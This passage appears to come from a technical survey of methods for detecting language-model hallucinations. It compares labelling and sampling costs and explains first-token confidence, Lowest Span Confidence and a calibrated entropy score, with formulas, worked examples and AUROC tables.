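Fitting a simple probe takes very little computing time. In Li and colleagues' table, SAPLMA takes 4.6 seconds including training, though it trains on only about 60 answers per dataset. Labelling the answers takes much longer. If a person needs one minute to check an answer, 1,000 labels take almost 17 hours.

A judge model can replace most of that work. Suppose each judgement takes ten times as much compute as generating one answer, because the judge is a larger model. Labelling 1,000 answers then takes as much compute as generating 10,000. A sampling method that needs five extra answers per question reaches that total after 2,000 questions, so the probe would use less compute in a service that handles more questions than that. However, the judge usually needs reference answers, which someone has to collect.

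Training an SEP requires no correctness labels, but it does require sampled answers to each training question. At the speed in Li and colleagues' runs, drawing ten samples for each of 1,000 training questions would take about 2.4 hours. Semantic entropy would take the same time for every 1,000 live questions, so the SEP saves sampling time overall once it has handled more questions than it was trained on.

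A single-pass geometric score saves the training, but choosing its settings still takes some labelled answers.

### Cheap scores from output probabilities

Like perplexity, several scores proposed in 2026 use the probabilities that the model computes while it writes, but they summarize them differently. These scores need neither hidden states nor extra answers.

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, use only the first token of the answer that carries content, skipping punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:". They take the $K=100$ most probable tokens at that position, rescale their probabilities $p_i$ to sum to one, and compute

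$$\phi=1-\frac{H}{\ln K},\qquad H=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\ln p_i.$$

Low first-token confidence is a warning sign of hallucination. If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 and the first-token confidence is 0.93. If the two probabilities are equal, the confidence falls to 0.85.

Gabriel and Wang tested this score with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and PopQA, another set of short factual questions. The main rival was semantic agreement, the share of ten sampled answers that mean the same as the original one. These are the average AUROCs:

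| Score | Answers generated | PopQA | TriviaQA | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 1 | 0.875 | 0.764 | 0.820 |
| Semantic agreement | 11 | 0.839 | 0.748 | 0.793 |
| Confidence stated in words | 1 | 0.705 | 0.695 | 0.700 |

First-token confidence beat semantic agreement in all six combinations of model and dataset, but the lead was statistically significant in only three, so Gabriel and Wang describe the two as matched. Combining them raised the AUROC by an average of 0.021 over first-token confidence alone. Sampling therefore added little information, although it required generating ten extra answers and running an entailment model many times.

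The study doesn't include perplexity, so it can't show whether first-token confidence works better than a score computed over the whole answer. With Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, first-token confidence scored 0.79, at the bottom of the 0.79 to 0.91 range for perplexity in the studies compared earlier.

The score also misses uncertainty that appears after the first token. For example, a model may give "George" a high probability and then split the next token's probability between "Washington" and "Mason". This problem is worse in long answers, because most of their claims come later.

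Lowest Span Confidence, which Qiao and colleagues introduced, looks for the weakest point anywhere in the answer. It averages the token probabilities within each word to get a word confidence $q_k$, then finds the pair of neighboring words with the lowest average:

$$R=-\ln\Big(\min_k\frac{q_k+q_{k+1}}{2}\Big).$$

Suppose the words of "The bridge opened in 1932" have confidences of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2. The weakest pair is "in 1932", with an average of 0.55, so the score is 0.60. If the model adds 15 more words with a confidence of 0.95 each, the score stays the same. Perplexity, with one token per word, falls from 1.52 to 1.15, because it averages over all the words and the date's low confidence counts for less. Computing the score takes one pass through the list of tokens.

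Qiao and colleagues compared it with perplexity and with semantic entropy from six extra answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama-2-7B, with an answer labelled correct if its sentence embedding is close enough to that of a reference:

| Dataset | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Lowest Span Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.736 | 0.753 | 0.746 |
| TriviaQA | 0.825 | 0.797 | 0.826 |
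| SQuAD | 0.388 | 0.755 | 0.840 |
| CoQA | 0.323 | 0.801 | 0.835 |

The large gains are on SQuAD and CoQA, where perplexity is far below chance. Answer length could explain this, because labels of this kind can mark a correct answer wrong if it contains extra words. Wordy answers also tend to have low perplexity, so perplexity would rate them as reliable even when they are labelled wrong. Lowest Span Confidence tends to rise with length, because it takes the minimum over more pairs in a longer answer.

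Two checks by Qiao and colleagues support this explanation. At a threshold that catches 80% of the wrong answers, Lowest Span Confidence falsely flags 30% of the correct answers in the shortest quarter and 71% in the longest. On 899 human-labelled responses from RAGTruth, it has an AUROC of 0.587, against 0.473 for perplexity. But when Qiao and colleagues compared only responses of similar length from the same task and model, the hallucinated one had the higher score in 52% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance.

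The third score, from *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, uses the entropy of the model's prediction at every token. It takes the average and the highest entropy in the answer and compares both with token entropies from earlier answers. If $F$ is the share of those earlier entropies at or below a given value, the Calibrated Entropy Score is

$$\mathrm{CES}=\sqrt{F(\bar h)\,F(h_{\max})}.$$

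An answer scores 0.83 if its average entropy is higher than that of 70% of earlier answers and its highest entropy is higher than that of 99%. The earlier answers should be correct, so they need labels. The paper also has a version that uses all earlier answers without labels, but the argument for it depends on the assumption that few are hallucinated.

The paper tested the score on eight question-answering datasets and ten models, including four that OpenAI offers only through an API. It reports that the score performed best among single-pass scores that need only output probabilities, and it found no statistically significant difference between the score and methods that need several answers.

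| Score | What it takes from the model | What it needs in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Probability of each generated token | Nothing |
| First-token confidence | The 100 highest probabilities at one token | Nothing |
| Lowest Span Confidence | Probability and text of each generated token | Nothing |
| Calibrated Entropy Score | All or the highest probabilities at every token | Earlier answers, preferably labelled |

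All four still need a threshold and token probabilities from the provider. If an API returns only a few probabilities per token, first-token confidence would have to use a smaller $K$, and Gabriel and Wang tested only $K=100$. If the provider returns only text, the operator can ask the model to state its confidence, pay for extra answers, or run the text through an open model.
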